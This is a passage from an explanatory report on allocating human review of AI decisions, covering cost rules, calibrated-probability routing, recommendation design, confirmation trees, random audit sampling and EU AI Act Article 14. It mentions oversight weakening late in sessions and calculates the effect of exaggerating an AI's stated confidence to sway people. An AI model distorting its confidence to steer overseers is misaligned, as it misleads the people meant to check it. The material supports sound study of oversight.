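The sceptic's case is strong where the true effects seem to vary little, as in the Dane County bail trial, where splitting the data changed little. It is weaker when the average covers very different tasks, as in the 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, where the standard deviation of the true effects was nearly five times the size of the average effect. A change in the direction of the effect is also more plausible for oversight than for aspirin, because reviewers both correct mistakes and introduce new ones.

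The average can be badly wrong for a rare segment, even where it is usually the best guess. Suppose review adds 20 points in one of 50 equal segments and nothing in the others. The true effects then have a standard deviation of only 2.8 points. With 84 cases per arm, the exceptional segment's result has a standard error of about 7 points. Shrinkage toward the average would turn a correct measurement of 20 points into an estimate of about 3. It reduces the typical error across all 50 segments but makes the estimate much worse for the one that matters most. A hospital with good reason to suspect such a segment should name it in advance and test it separately.

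## Where should human review be placed once the differences are known?

An organisation that knows the effect of review in each segment can turn it into a rule by putting a price on errors and on reviewers' time. It should review a case if

fall in the chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of the review.

(If some errors do more harm than others, the left-hand side becomes the fall in expected loss.) In the invented escalation example, review prevented 2 errors per 100 easy cases and 10 per 100 hard ones. Suppose an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. Reviewing an easy case is worth $2 and reviewing a hard one is worth $10, so only the hard cases are worth reviewing. With 1,000 cases of each kind, reviewing only the hard ones gives a net gain of $5,000, while reviewing everything gives $2,000. A manager who knew only that review prevented an average of 6 errors per 100 cases would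 have valued each review at $6 and reviewed everything.

If reviewers' hours are fixed, the organisation can rank segments by the harm that an hour of review prevents, and work down the list until the hours run out. This order can differ from a ranking by harm prevented per case. If a hard case took six times as long to review as an easy one, but reviewing it prevented less than six times as much harm, the easy cases would come first.

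The rule uses the best estimate of each effect, often a shrunken one, whether or not it is statistically significant. If review probably adds 8 points in some segment but might add nothing, leaving that segment unreviewed is a worse gamble at these prices than reviewing it.

In human review, a person usually sees the AI's answer before deciding, but a person can also decide without seeing it, which worked well for the radiologists on X-rays where the AI was uncertain. Each segment can therefore go to the AI alone, a person alone, or a person who sees the AI's answer. The last two take roughly the same amount of a person's time, so the choice between them depends mainly on accuracy. The AI should decide alone unless the more accurate of those two options outperforms it by enough to justify the person's time.

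### Measuring how people respond to the AI's confidence

Testing every possible arrangement would take too many experiments. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a shortcut for yes-or-no decisions. It requires an AI that gives calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true are true. The researchers then measure how often the AI gives each probability *x*, and *V*(*x*), the chance that a person who sees *x* decides correctly.

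When the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If that probability is higher than *V*(*x*), the AI should decide; otherwise, a person should.

The shape of *V* determines whether the AI should show people the exact probability. If *V* curves upwards, people do better when they see 40% on some cases and 60% on others than when they see 50% on all cases, so the AI should show its exact figure. If confident predictions make people stop trying, *V* can curve the other way in places, and a vaguer signal may work better.

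The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system chose their cases. This assumption lets the researchers predict the results of untested arrangements.

In the first stage of a fact-checking test, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave for each statement being true without searching the web. They were right 73.5% of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The average effect of oversight was therefore almost zero, but the fitted curve shows that gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others.

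| AI's probability that the statement is true | Person who sees it | AI alone | Effect of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | −3 points |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | +12 points |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | +7 points |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | −2 points |

People improved on the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and made things worse outside that range. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried arrangements based on these results.

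| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The best arrangement was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and it took 55% less of their time. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the statements between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Separate rules for stronger and weaker fact-checkers, or for more and less diligent ones, would have raised predicted accuracy by half a point at most.

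### Overconfidence and reduced effort

Participants did worse than a confident AI because they gave its probability too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues trace this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, gave their own evidence about the right weight and the AI's far too little. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

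People also made less effort when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. This did modest damage, mainly on statements that the AI rated as probably false, where seeing the AI's probability lowered the accuracy of people's own information by about 3 points.

The researchers then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. They assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best arrangement would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. It would be 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone, whereas the gain with GPT-4o was 2.3 points. Having people decide everything with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83%.

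The gains from these arrangements don't account for the cost of people's time. Dividing the gains by the share of statements that people decide gives about 5 points per human decision with GPT-4o and about 3 with Sol. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, sending people all of those statements would break even with GPT-4o and lose money with Sol. The organisation would do better to send only the most uncertain ones.

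### Advice for people who will override it

Organisations that can't let an AI decide alone can still choose what it recommends. Most train it to give the recommendation that would be best if everyone followed it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) points out that a recommendation matters only if it changes the decision. Advice to hire a good candidate is useful only if the manager would otherwise have rejected them and will take the advice. The AI should therefore give the best advice for the cases in which people will follow it.

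In a test of this, 1,083 people each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them, but the sales and communications applicants were a mix of good and bad. Either the job or the personality type alone, if used perfectly, was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

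One algorithm gave the best advice for each personality type across all applicants. Another left out the engineers and gave the best advice for everyone else. This changed the recommendation for only one of the five types, from "hire" to "don't hire".

| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best if everyone follows it | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best for applicants other than engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |

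If people had always followed the second algorithm's recommendations, their decisions could have been no more accurate than if they had always followed the first's. The second algorithm led to better decisions because people overrode it for engineers and often followed it for everyone else. A company that tried to minimise overrides would have picked the first algorithm and made worse decisions.

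The experiment made this unusually easy because participants could see a chart of how job and personality determined ability, and the designers knew exactly where people needed no help. When designers don't know this, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm to prevent the mistakes people make when they work alone. That approach relies on people taking advice more readily where their own decisions are poor, and the fact-checkers' overconfidence is some reason to doubt that they do.

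Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the AI's confidence to overcome people's reluctance to follow it would help only if they took the figures at face value. Showing 100% whenever the true figure is at least 75%, with similar distortions elsewhere, would then raise fact-checkers' accuracy to 74.7%. Once they learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than with undistorted figures.

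### Two independent opinions

The hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives people no AI advice, which avoids the problem of how they respond to it. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated the tree by recombining more than 41,000 existing human decisions instead of running it with live participants. The decisions came from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset. The difference ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points and was 4.45 points overall.

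The tree's gain depends on how often the AI is right. The tree did 10.4 points better than people who had the AI's advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. People who disagreed with the AI mostly kept their own answer, accepting correct advice only 34% of the time and rejecting wrong advice 80% of the time. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tree did better overall. If the AI had been right in only about 53% of cases, the two effects would have cancelled out.

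A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, averaged over the ten datasets, the tree was about as accurate as the AI alone. The two can give different answers only when the first person disagrees with the AI, which happened in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of those, and the tiebreakers' percentages imply that they were also right in about 21.

That average hides large differences between tasks. If *h* is the accuracy of each person, *a* is the accuracy of the AI, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

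*ha* + *h*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

When judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and the formula gives 95%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and the formula gives 69%. The tree would raise accuracy a lot in the first task and lower it a lot in the second. Real gains will usually be smaller than the formula predicts, because cases that fool the AI often fool people too.

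The tree also takes more human work than ordinary review, since one person judges every case and a second judges between 22% and 49% of them. Berger and colleagues suggest saving expensive experts for the disagreements. An organisation could also combine the tree with selective review, letting the AI handle the segments where it clearly outperforms people and using the tree for the rest.

### Spending a limited budget while learning

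All of these methods need data on where the AI goes wrong, and collecting it takes people's time. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of human answers between tasks when nobody knows at the start which tasks the AI does badly. The goal is to estimate an average for each task, such as the average answer to a survey question, not to correct individual decisions. But an organisation that wants to know the AI's error rate in each segment has much the same problem.

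Their method starts with three human answers per task. It then estimates each task's difficulty, which is how much human answers vary after making the best use of the AI's predictions. The next human answer goes to the task with the highest value of

importance × (estimated difficulty + allowance for uncertainty) / (cost × answers so far<sup>2</sup>).

The square is there because each extra answer reduces a task's error by less than the one before. The allowance is largest for tasks with few answers, so a task that seems easy after only a few will be checked again.

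The researchers tested the method on a real survey with 68 questions, using an AI that predicted each respondent's answers. The method matched the accuracy of spreading human answers evenly while using up to 4.5% fewer of them. In simulated data where the AI's quality varied more between tasks, it used up to 22.7% fewer. But in the real survey, spreading answers evenly worked better when there were fewer than about 1,650 in total, so an organisation should probably spread its human reviews evenly at first.

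### What happens after the rule takes effect

Reviewers may behave differently, and possibly better, once they see only hard cases. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people's response to a recommendation depends on the whole rule behind it. Agarwal and colleagues consider a rule under which the AI accepts statements that are probably true and sends the rest to people without showing them its probability estimates. People judged 61.2% of those remaining statements correctly when they were mixed in with the others. The researchers predict that this would rise to 65.3% if people knew they were seeing only the more doubtful ones, because they would be more willing to call a statement false.

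The fact-checking experiment also predicted accuracy well when people saw only uncertain statements, but each participant judged just eight of them. That is weak evidence for how well someone would judge such statements if they did nothing else all week. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the refusal rate was far lower late in a session than early in it. An organisation should therefore measure the effect of review again after its rule takes effect.

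The AI and the mix of cases will also change. Unlike a fixed list of segments, a rule based on calibrated probabilities can partly adjust by itself, since a better AI will be uncertain less often and will send fewer cases to people. But calibration can fail when a new kind of case arrives. Statements that the AI rates at 90% may then be true only 75% of the time, and the rule will still keep them away from reviewers.

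Segments can also correlate with protected characteristics such as race or sex, even if the rule never uses them. Suppose an AI that screens loan applications is confident about 90% of applicants from one ethnic group but only 60% from another, perhaps because it learned from fewer of their records. A rule that sends uncertain cases to people will review the second group four times as often. Those applicants may get more accurate decisions, but they will wait longer and be more exposed to any prejudice among the reviewers. The organisation needs to compare error rates and delays by group, because review rates alone don't show whether the results are fair.

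The most serious objection is that a segment without review stops producing evidence about whether it needs review. Ye and colleagues saw a mild version of this in one of the methods they compared, which chose some tasks at random but did so less often over time. It rarely returned to questions whose difficulty it had underestimated early, and its results stayed about 3.5% worse than the ideal, while the main method's results came within 1.2%.

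It is best to keep reviewing some randomly chosen cases in every segment. Suppose the AI's accuracy in an otherwise unreviewed segment falls from 95% to 90%. If reviewers can reliably recognise a mistake, checking 200 random cases gives about an 85% chance of detecting the fall. In the example with $5 reviews, reviewing an easy case loses $3 on average, so reviewing 200 costs a net $600.

The sample should be a fixed number of cases from each segment rather than a percentage. Two hundred cases are 1% of a segment with 20,000 cases a month but half of a segment with 400. A 1% sample would include only four cases a month from the smaller segment, which may be the one where mistakes are most dangerous.

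Reviewing random cases reveals the AI's mistakes, but measuring the effect of oversight also requires leaving a few random cases without it, even in segments where people normally decide. In segments where review may do harm, reviewers can record their decisions without putting them into effect.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

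- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the amendment keeps the Act's core requirements but gives organisations more time to prepare for the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety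 laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Article 14 seems to allow review that varies by case. It requires oversight to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not require a person to check every decision. The one clear exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt.

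No court has tested this reading. Even under it, someone must be able to step in on the cases the AI decides alone, and an overseer who never saw those cases would struggle to notice that the system had begun to fail. Reviewing a random sample of them would therefore help an organisation comply. Other laws may be stricter. The EU's data protection law, for example, separately restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people.
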